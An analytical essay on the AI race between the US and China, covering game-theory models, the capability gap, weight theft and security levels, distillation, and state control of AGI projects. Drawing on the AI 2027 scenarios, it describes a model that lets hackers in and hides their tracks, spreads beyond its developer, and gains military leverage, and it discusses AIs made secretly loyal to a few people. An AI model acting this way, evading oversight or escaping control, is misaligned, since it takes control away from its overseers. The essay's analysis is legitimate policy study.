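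### Is it a stag hunt?

Some critics think a stag hunt is a better model of the race than the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter does best when they all cooperate, so the only reason to go after a rabbit is the fear that the others will.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they say, a state that builds it risks a pre-emptive attack by its rival, losing control of a system able to defeat a superpower, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. A state that understood these risks would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

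In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table fits their argument only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first.) If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 1 + *p* for racing, so a state should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine. This very low threshold supports their claim that verification needn't be perfect.

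The required *p* is low because winning alone is assumed to be worth only 2. If it were worth 8, *p* would have to be above one in three. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make pausing the better choice. Which game it is therefore depends on what a state expects to get if it wins, and that depends largely on whether it expects to control the AI it has built. OpenBrain's executives, who doubt the evidence against Agent-4, would assign winning a much higher value than its safety team would.

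The 2013 model supports the same conclusion. A laggard facing a completely safe leader gets about 1 − *D* by cutting corners and 1 − *e* by holding back, where *D* is the gap between the two countries and *e* is how much they fear each other. It cuts corners if *D* is smaller than *e* and holds back if *D* is larger, so the same two countries could be in either game.

In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, an agreement is possible but not necessarily likely, because racing can still be rational. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If American leaders consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will build superintelligence.

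Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, make a broader version of the objection. They contrast the stag hunt with the game of chicken in *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. They say AI isn't like chicken, because one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it, and both gain from trade and from avoiding military mistakes. This argument is persuasive about AI as a commercial product, but much less persuasive as an answer to the takeover scenarios, whose characters are fighting over lasting dominance, which two countries can't both have.

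### The gap in 2026

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind the American frontier, with capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had said the same of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the previous November.

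CAISI's method comes from exam scoring, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The trend line draws on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 12 times DeepSeek V4's.

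DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of only two months. Much of the difference between that figure and CAISI's estimate of eight months comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. CAISI's estimate seems better, even though it comes from the government of one of the competitors, because developers can't tune a model to a test they haven't seen and CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results.

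The figure is limited as a measure of how long a developer could pause. It compares publicly available models, whereas the scenarios are about models that companies keep to themselves. It also measures a past gap. An American company reached DeepSeek's present level eight months before DeepSeek did, but DeepSeek could take more or less time than that to reach the present American level. It might take longer if American companies stopped releasing models that others can learn from.

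Today's eight-month lead is close to the leads at the start of the scenarios. DeepCent trails by about six months in mid-2026, and the Chinese developer in Clymer's story trails by seven. Eight months is four times the gap that OpenBrain's committee faces in October 2027, but that comparison makes today's lead look safer than it is. If a Chinese developer got AI that made its overall progress five times faster, it could cover eight months of ordinary progress in about seven weeks, so the lead could shrink to the two months in *AI 2027* without any theft. But American developers would probably get such AI first, and the gap would widen while they alone had it. We can't tell from the current gap which effect would be larger.

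### Widen the lead, or make it matter less

An eight-month lead is too short for the one or two extra years of safety work that Amodei hopes for. Anyone who shares his views therefore has a good reason to widen the lead before pausing, which the restrictions on China he supports are meant to do.

The alternative is an agreement that makes losing the lead less harmful. *AI 2040* is one such plan, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its proposals as slower research, more openness from the labs, and power spread across more companies and countries. Spreading power is risky if the agreement fails, because in the 2013 model extra competitors always add to the danger when everyone knows everyone's capability.

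In that model, safety is *D*/*e*, so up to a point, doubling the lead *D* does as much good as halving the enmity *e*. But widening the lead may also raise enmity. If chip restrictions double *D* from 0.1 to 0.2 but also double *e* from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level stays at 0.25. The Global Times's angry response to Amodei's essay suggests that this effect is real, though one newspaper's reaction is weak evidence of its size. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival with some hope of winning has less reason to attack. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China considers war once OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute.

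A lead can also help bring about an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the rewards for coming first are high, the pact holds only when the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A government that wants both a long lead and a deal may therefore have to stop widening its lead at some point, but no one has measured where that point is.

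### Would a leader spend its lead?

In the 2013 model, the leader gains nothing from winning by a larger margin, so it always puts all its spare capability into safety. But a real company can turn a larger margin into sales, and a government can turn it into military power. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market is now tied to AI, which gives many people outside the labs a reason to oppose a slowdown.

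The eight months are also the gap between the best American models and the best Chinese one, not the lead of any one company. An American company that paused for that long would probably fall behind another American company well before DeepSeek caught up. Experts cited by Fortune say this is why the labs want rules that apply to all of them at once. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd for anyone who understands the stakes. The short, partial pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic that summer used up only a little of the American lead.

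A longer lead would weaken a developer's best excuse for continuing, but that may not be enough to make it pause. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders are three months ahead when they turn down China's offer of a pause. The repair would take about that long by the estimate in the slowdown ending, so they refuse even though their lead is finally long enough to stop.

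## Why do scenarios have China steal the model, and how likely is that?

A rival that steals the leading developer's weights can catch up without discovering anything itself, as soon as the stolen copy is running. The plot of *AI 2027* needs something like this. DeepCent is short of chips and falling behind on algorithms, so if China hadn't stolen Agent-2 in February 2027, it is hard to see how DeepCent could be only two months behind that October, when the committee votes on Agent-4.

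### The theft of Agent-2

In the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain's executives realise in early 2026 that China could speed up its research by nearly 50% by stealing Agent-1. A year later, Agent-2 is much more valuable to steal because it triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain keeps the model inside the company, and only a small group, including several dozen US officials, knows everything it can do. Chinese spies have also infiltrated the company.

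In February 2027 OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government. Officials care most about its hacking ability. It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can run at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, but the President only adds security requirements to its defence contract. These come too late to stop China, whose leaders order their spies and hackers to steal the weights. A monitoring AI detects an unusual transfer, and the evidence clearly indicates that a state was responsible. Russia also tries to steal the weights but fails.

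The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has moved 40% of its AI compute into a guarded zone and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. A contest between companies has become a security crisis. Anyone at OpenBrain who wants to pause must now take into account a rival that is using OpenBrain's own model to speed up its research.

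The AI Futures Project includes the theft again in its 2026 scenario, which has three leading American companies. All three get military and intelligence staff, but the theft changes their behaviour very little because each still expects to lose to an American competitor if it slows down.

A second theft in that scenario, in October 2027, does more damage. Agent-4 lets the hackers in and covers their tracks, and nobody in Washington finds out. By the time the President orders Agent-4 shut down, a copy has reached DeepCent and shared its algorithmic insights with the Chinese model. By November China is ahead for the first time. OpenBrain's safety team asks for the same shutdown in the original story, but here it fails because China also has a copy of the model.

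A government that discovers a theft has more reason to race, because it sees that its lead has shrunk. If the theft goes unnoticed, the government overestimates its lead and may be more willing to pause. The security crisis in *AI 2027* therefore depends on OpenBrain detecting the theft as it happens, and a mistaken accusation of theft might have caused much the same crisis.

### RAND's five security levels

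The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the strongest kind of attack that a system can probably stop. Dean (2025), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, summarised RAND's scale in a supplement called *Security Forecast*, and the budgets below come from that summary.

| Level | Strongest attack it can probably stop | Attacker's budget |
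|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professional hackers | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

OpenBrain's security is at SL2 in early 2026 and SL3 by the middle of that year, which is still two levels below the SL5 meant to stop attacks like a theft ordered by China's leaders. The theft is therefore plausible by RAND's definitions.

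In Dean's account, the theft leads OpenBrain to raise the security of its model weights to SL4, and China doesn't steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 in the original story. The plot depends on security failing once and then holding. If China could steal every new model, OpenBrain would have almost no lead to use, and if it could steal none, the committee would probably have had the three months it needed.

### How secure are the laboratories?

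AI companies don't publish their security level, as a speaker points out in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI. Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 for their weights in December 2024, largely because he assumed that around 1,000 employees at each worked with the weights every day. He thought Google might be at SL3. He forecast that companies would reach SL3 in 2026. He estimated that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5.

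OpenAI's statement of October 2026, which Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reproduces, describes a security programme "designed to protect against" everyone from insiders to nation states, but the company doesn't claim to have achieved this. Nevo, who led RAND's study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, so he presumably doesn't think the companies have reached that level.

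Outsiders tested the security of two of the companies in 2026. In July, three researchers from Hacktron broke into OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes Hacktron as a small firm in India. The researchers reached OpenAI's internal code in under 72 hours and spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). That figure leaves out their own time, but it is well within the SL2 budget. RAND set its scale before AI agents could do this kind of work, so its budgets may now overstate what an attack costs.

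In October the start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours and reached salary data, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about the company's most advanced models. Anthropic told reporters that nobody had reached its code, its weights or its customers' conversations with Claude, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications. Infobae notes that Cathedral sells cybersecurity and so benefits from an alarming result, but Alex Stamos, an outside security expert who reviewed the findings, agreed that Cathedral had "found something big".

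RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that a senior US official concluded foreign intelligence services could get in just as easily. They could probably reach the same office systems, but that doesn't show they could reach the weights. Cathedral had spent several days failing to get through Anthropic's own software before it turned to weaker products from outside suppliers. That is mildly encouraging about the better-protected parts of the company, though it doesn't test whether they would withstand a state.

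A spy might not need the weights, however. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and someone can pass on some of them in a brief conversation. Dean compares stealing about a kilobyte of such insights with stealing two terabytes of weights, which is two billion times as much data (he says a million). Meeting transcripts and internal code are obvious places to look for these insights, so the 2026 break-ins are more worrying for research ideas than for weights.

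The race may help explain the weak security. Infobae argues that an hour spent protecting sales software is an hour not spent on the next model, and that developers in a race always put the model first. "Always" is too strong, but the incentive is real. The theft in *AI 2027* is therefore partly a result of the race, and it then intensifies that race.

### What thieves are known to have taken

As of late October 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed that China, or any other state, had stolen a frontier AI model's weights.

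Some model weights have leaked without any known state operation. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

The best-documented Chinese case concerns hardware and infrastructure. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking more than 1,000 confidential files while secretly working for two companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into supercomputers. Ding pleaded not guilty to 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Such files could help a rival train its own models, but wouldn't give it access to the models Google has already trained.

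In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and accused him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* quotes OpenAI as saying it had no indication that he took weights, source code or customer data, and reports no link to China. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* mentions an earlier claim that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic, made by a whistleblower who offered no evidence.

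The lack of a confirmed theft is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Security professionals Dean polled at workshops strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend workshops on AI security may be more worried than most, but their view fits what is known about the defences. A theft in the next few years seems likely enough to justify including one in the scenarios. A theft that happens in the month when it matters most, and that OpenBrain detects at once, is a much more specific prediction and therefore less likely.

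### Distillation and open models

China's developers may have less need to steal weights because they can train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. TechRadar's *We will be taking action to protect American innovation* reports that they allegedly used networks of proxies and tricks to get round the models' safeguards. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

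The charge of distillation comes from one side of the race, but it is credible because distillation requires only access to a model's answers. Amodei's essay called for measures against distillation, and the Global Times attacked it. The attack may be fair about his motives, but it doesn't rebut the charge.

Stealing the weights, as China does in *AI 2027*, gives the thief the original model, whereas distillation produces an imitation trained on the model's answers. The imitation may lack abilities that those answers didn't reveal. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes attempts to capture a model's reasoning as well as its outputs, which would help the imitation match the original.

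As Chinese developers catch up by other means, they also have less to gain from a theft, which they may be able to carry out only once. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek is about eight months behind. If so, a theft could gain it eight months at most, less the time it needed to get the stolen model running.

But distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-2 to the public at the time of the theft, so DeepCent can't distil it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models are the real risk for this reason. When OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept a model it didn't fully trust away from the public, but it also left theft as the main way for a rival to get it. If companies withhold more of their best models, distillation will become less useful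 and theft more tempting.

### A stolen model still needs compute

According to RAND, a thief needs compute and the model's architecture to use stolen weights. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a model cost less than a cent per thousand words or so, which is cheap enough for a criminal who wants to misuse it.

DeepCent needs a lot of compute to use the stolen model, because it has to run thousands of copies as researchers and find enough chips for their experiments. China has only about a seventh of America's compute, so the theft doesn't settle the race. China goes from about six months behind to holding a very recent copy of OpenBrain's best model, but in March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which quadruples its algorithmic progress. DeepCent is two months behind again by September and three months behind by November.

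Smuggling could ease the shortage, though chips are much harder to steal in bulk than a model file. The Cipher Brief reports that a Houston businessman pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. That is very little compared with OpenBrain's $200 billion of computing equipment in 2026.

### If China catches up without stealing

The vote on Agent-4 could happen without any theft. The committee cares that DeepCent is two months behind, and its reasoning would be the same if DeepCent had reached that point through distillation or its own research.

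If China didn't steal the model, the military crisis in *AI 2027* would be milder. The President would have much less reason to attack DeepCent in February, and the two countries might not move forces around Taiwan. Officials would probably still tighten security at OpenBrain, because they are already excited about Agent-2's hacking before the theft. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 would also lose its easiest way out of OpenBrain. It spreads to computers around the world from the stolen copy at DeepCent, and would otherwise have to smuggle out its own weights, which it treats as a last resort.

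The argument against pausing depends on how China catches up. If American companies paused, a developer that only copies would soon run out of better models to distil or steal, so it could catch up but would struggle to overtake them. DeepCent is more dangerous because it uses Agent-2 to do its own research. If China caught up entirely through its own research, a unilateral pause would be even harder to defend, and better security at OpenBrain would not slow China down.

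## What happens when the state takes over the AGI project?

In *AI 2027*, both governments respond to the race by taking charge of their AI companies. China moves first, in mid-2026, and goes further. The General Secretary distrusts software companies and would rather build up manufacturing, but hawks in the party persuade him that he can no longer ignore AGI. He begins by making China's AI companies share information. Over the next year, their best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, where they pool their algorithms, data and compute.

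Much of this effort moves to the Centralized Development Zone, or CDZ, at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The zone has a huge datacentre, with guarded offices and housing for the researchers. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go there, and by the end of 2027 it holds about 70% of the country's AI compute. The AI Futures Project describes centralization as China's only advantage. American companies together have seven times China's compute, but they compete with one another, and OpenBrain has only twice as much as DeepCent.

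The American government gains control of OpenBrain mainly through a contract, without ever taking ownership. The contract starts in 2026 with ordinary defence work such as cybersecurity and data analysis. In February 2027 the President reads a memo with options up to full nationalization. His advisers from the tech industry warn him that nationalization would destroy what makes the company valuable, so he only tightens the security terms. In May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and by August the government is wiretapping employees. In October the government amends the contract to create the Oversight Committee, through which officials help manage the company and which will vote on Agent-4. The White House also considers replacing the CEO, but backs off after employees protest.

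In the slowdown ending, the president goes further and uses the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. He shuts down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The consolidation goes smoothly because the other companies' leaders accept token payments, get places in the merged project and bring no lawsuits. A single determined lawsuit could have caused a delay that OpenBrain had no time for.

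### "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a similar merger in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge, Congress provides trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The labs could remain private and work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Aschenbrenner points out that even this would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since no company may possess a complete nuclear weapon.

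He mainly argues that the state will take over the project whether or not anyone likes it, but he also thinks this is the least bad option. He argues that a start-up can't keep out Chinese spies, shouldn't command what amounts to a military force, and can't give up its lead for safety unless its competitors do the same. He also wants a government that can offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agree not to build their own.

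Aschenbrenner imagines a project whose safety measurements have become ambiguous. Its leaders are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee faces almost the same choice. Aschenbrenner wants a government chain of command to make this decision, though he admits he isn't confident the government would be competent. OpenBrain's committee includes government officials, and it could still decide either way.

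*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report, puts the security argument more bluntly, claiming that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). If true, this is a strong argument for government help with security, but a weaker one for a merger. In *AI 2027*, the government imposes some of OpenBrain's security measures on its competitors too, while they are still separate companies.

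### How state control could make a takeover more likely

State control brings secrecy, and the security screening involved can remove the people most likely to raise an alarm. When OpenBrain's staff need clearances, the company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathisers, the last group for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Five months later somebody leaks the memo on Agent-4 anyway, and the public anger that follows contributes to the vote to slow down. If the screening had worked better, the committee would have faced much less pressure to stop.

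A secret project also has fewer outside experts to check its work. OpenBrain has promised to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its models before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment. The British therefore get no access to Agent-3 until August 2027, when the White House gives close allies limited use of some copies. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain quickly vets the outside researchers who help expose Agent-4, but a real classified project might struggle to vet people that quickly.

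A government also has military uses for AI, and it may want them most when it most fears its rival. Agent-5 gains much of its power by promising the armed forces a way to counter Chinese weapons. Officials who depend on an AI for defence aren't well placed to decide to switch it off.

A merged project is also a single point of failure. In the slowdown ending, China's leaders suspect by January 2028 that DeepCent's model is misaligned. Hundreds of experts claim to have a solution that won't reduce performance much. The party tells DeepCent to adopt one, and everyone present thinks it will work. No other Chinese developer is trying a different method in case it fails. The CDZ is also an obvious target. By February 2028, American cyberattacks and DeepCent's precautions against them have slowed China's progress by 40%. The most promising targets are the zone's power, its chip deliveries and the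 few people who work there.

### How it could make a takeover less likely

The best argument for a merger is that it ends the race among American companies. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the leading American companies are nearly level, and the Chinese company DeepCent is more than six months behind. An American company that paused for three months on its own would fall behind the others, but a merged project could pause that long and still be ahead of China.

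In the original story, DeepCent is only two months behind, so a merger can't help in that way. Instead, it gives OpenBrain more compute. DeepCent catches up while OpenBrain is building a safer model, but by February 2028, according to the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's AI is speeding up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. The merger therefore lets OpenBrain build a safer model and still regain its lead, but it also makes war more likely, because it frightens China into considering it.

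One project is easier to stop or negotiate over than several. China's General Secretary can offer a pause in November 2027 because he controls almost all of his country's AI compute. A president dealing with half a dozen independent companies would have to make each of them comply with any deal he made. But merging the projects doesn't make either government want a deal. In the slowdown ending, each side has a single project by December, and diplomats still can't get the two leaders to agree.

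### Who would control the merged project?

If a small group used AI to seize power and kept control of the AI, that wouldn't be an AI takeover, but other people might be just as unable to take their power back. A merger could make such a coup easier.

In the slowdown ending, a few executives and security staff could secretly change the Spec, OpenBrain's rules for its models, so that the AIs are loyal to them while appearing to obey everyone else. Some members of the new leadership are tempted to do this. An executive might think he has to act before the President takes control of the AIs, while the President might think that nobody elected the executive who controls them now. The merger has ended the race between American companies, but the leaders of the merged project now have a similar reason to race one another.

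None of them acts, partly because they fear betrayal by their allies or by the AIs. Better safety research also helps, because methods that reveal a model's misaligned thoughts can also reveal hidden loyalties. The committee then requires all its members to approve changes to the Spec and lets them read one another's conversations with the AI. When an election approaches, it gives both major parties equal access, partly because someone might otherwise blow the whistle. These rules are sensible, but they leave ten to twenty people, all technology executives or government officials, in control of superintelligence.

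### One project or several?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers this risk in a rough research note. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, tentatively and with great uncertainty, that merging Western AGI projects into one would be bad because it would concentrate power. It recommends working on good versions of both a single project and multiple projects instead of pushing for a merger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a single project under direct US government control.

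Aschenbrenner also fears concentrated power, but he sees it as a reason to put the government in charge. He thinks the head of a private lab could use superintelligence to overthrow the US government without the staff's help, because AI would have replaced most of them. He would rather rely on courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. These checks have lasted for centuries, he argues, whereas the AI labs' own governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested.

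The point about replaced staff also weakens his own case. A general's refusal matters because a president needs soldiers to carry out an order. If AIs do the work of soldiers and officials, a president may need no more cooperation than a CEO does. Similar checks would therefore need to be built into the AI itself, for example by making it refuse illegal orders from anyone.

Several competing projects offer cruder protection, because none can easily overpower all the others. This works only while they stay roughly equal. If an intelligence explosion turns a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, the country could still end up with one dominant project, without any of the rules a planned merger might have included.

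Another reason to favour one project is that each extra developer is another chance for someone to build a misaligned AI, so fewer attempts may mean less risk. But the government might be able to protect a few companies almost as well as one. A merger's effect on the pace of research is also hard to predict. A merged project would have more compute but probably more bureaucracy, and fewer teams trying different ideas. In *AI 2027*, the extra compute matters more. If the bureaucracy mattered more, America would have more time for safety work but a smaller lead over China to protect that time.

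### What Washington did in 2025 and 2026

By November 2026 the US government had not merged the leading AI companies or taken over any of them. One test of how much control it did have is whether officials could overrule a company on what it trained, ran or sold.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is about using AI for science and doesn't put companies' own AI development under government management. The order directs the Department of Energy, the national laboratories, universities and large AI companies to build a shared platform for scientific research. It describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and the investment newsletter Banyan Hill accepts that comparison in *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*.

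The White House Accord of September 2026 is also weak. The companies that signed it agreed to internal and external reviews of their work, according to KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

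The Super Intelligence Force resembles Aschenbrenner's Project less than its name suggests. Trump announced it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Trump's post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), tasked it with coordinating the federal effort to keep America ahead in "Super Intelligence", his preferred term for AI. It has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not operate as a research laboratory. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter is to strengthen the government's response to AI incidents under existing powers.

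Clayton may also ask for mandatory incident reporting. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, he cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing as a reason to consider it. Mandatory reporting would help officials learn of problems sooner, but wouldn't by itself let them stop a project. The Justice Department's own task force coordinates investigations and lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It could punish a company for breaking the law, but that is far less control than running the company.

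The Pentagon came closer to taking control in February 2026, when it gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its AI, Claude. If the company refused, the Pentagon might label it a "supply chain risk" or compel it under the DPA, according to ExoBrain's *weekly AI news* (2026). It is odd to make both threats, since the first treats Claude as too risky for the government's suppliers and the second treats it as too useful to do without. In *AI 2027*, the government doesn't draw up plans to use the DPA until August 2027, and the President uses it to support a company that has slowed down for safety. The real threat came 18 months earlier and was meant to remove a company's limits on how the military could use its model. This case is a challenge for anyone who wants the state in charge because it would be more careful than a start-up.

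Export controls gave the government actual control, at least for the weeks when Anthropic suspended two of its models to comply with them. US export rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so they can affect a company's staff as well as its customers. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's security clearance requirements have a similar effect on its foreign employees.

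National security agencies gained influence in other ways too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a 2 June executive order that gives the National Security Agency a formal role in decisions about AI. It also describes a memorandum that requires testing of the AI systems the national security agencies use, a demand any large customer might make.

These measures mostly concern who may use a model and for what. None is known to give officials a vote on whether a company keeps using a suspect model for its own research, a power OpenBrain's committee has. The administration does not seem eager to have that power. Clayton has argued against a pause because other countries would continue. David Sacks, Trump's previous AI czar, supports a slowdown but told company leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to KIOS. The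 government has adopted the aim of winning the race but leaves the decision to stop largely to the companies.

This doesn't refute either forecast. In *AI 2027* the government has little more than defence contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, and Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a government project until 2027 or 2028.

### China's developers in 2026

China has departed further from *AI 2027*, in which the merger is already under way by mid-2026 and DeepCent's collective has almost half of the country's AI compute. The real DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were still developing separate models and publishing the weights of their main ones for anyone to download. That September, American agencies accused six separate Chinese companies of distillation. Beijing could be secretly making its developers share information, and even in *AI 2027* the full merger takes another year. But a government gathering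 its best researchers in a guarded zone would probably not let them give away their models.

If China's developers stay separate, DeepCent also loses the concentrated compute that keeps it in the race. Several companies would have to divide China's limited supply, and each would have far less than half as much as OpenBrain.

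## What do essays that urge America to win share with stories that warn of takeover?

Aschenbrenner wants the government to run the AGI project because he thinks America must reach superintelligence before China does. He argues this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and parts of it closely resemble the plot of *AI 2027*. In both, China steals American secrets, the two countries rush through an intelligence explosion, and a few months may decide who dominates the world.

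Three other texts make related arguments. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which Katzke and Futerman quote, Amodei calls for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) compares a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead with one in which China has nearly caught up, and urges policymakers to bring about the first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, instead proposes managing the race by having states threaten to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

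### Five shared premises

| Premise | *AI 2027* | *Situational Awareness* | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Anthropic's *2028* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | July 2027 | Around 2027 | Companies already have projects aimed at superintelligence | "Transformative" AI by 2028 |
| Intelligence explosion | Five months from AGI to superintelligence | Months could separate human-level from far superhuman AI | An "intelligence recursion" of rapidly evolving AIs | Models help build their successors, faster each time |
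| Decisive strategic advantage | Officials wonder if six months is enough | One to three years would do, and months might | One state could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power | A lead of 12 to 24 months would be "enormously advantageous" |
| China is close behind | Two months behind in October 2027 | Behind in 2024, but able to outbuild the US and steal its algorithms | Superpowers can already sabotage each other's projects | At least several months behind |
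| The state steps in | A defence contract, then an Oversight Committee | A government project by 2027 or 2028 | Superintelligence is "inescapably" a national security matter | Tighter export controls and action against distillation |

The match is loosest in the last two columns. Hendrycks and his co-authors need a rival that can sabotage a project, but that rival need not be close behind. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. But the company also describes something that looks a lot like a permanent win. It hopes to "lock in" its lead, and in its favourable scenario the lead attracts allies and talent that extend it further.

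Agreement among these texts is weak evidence for their premises, since Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both came from OpenAI and Amodei runs Anthropic. Many experts expected AGI much later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened considerably since then.

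### How a short lead could become dominance

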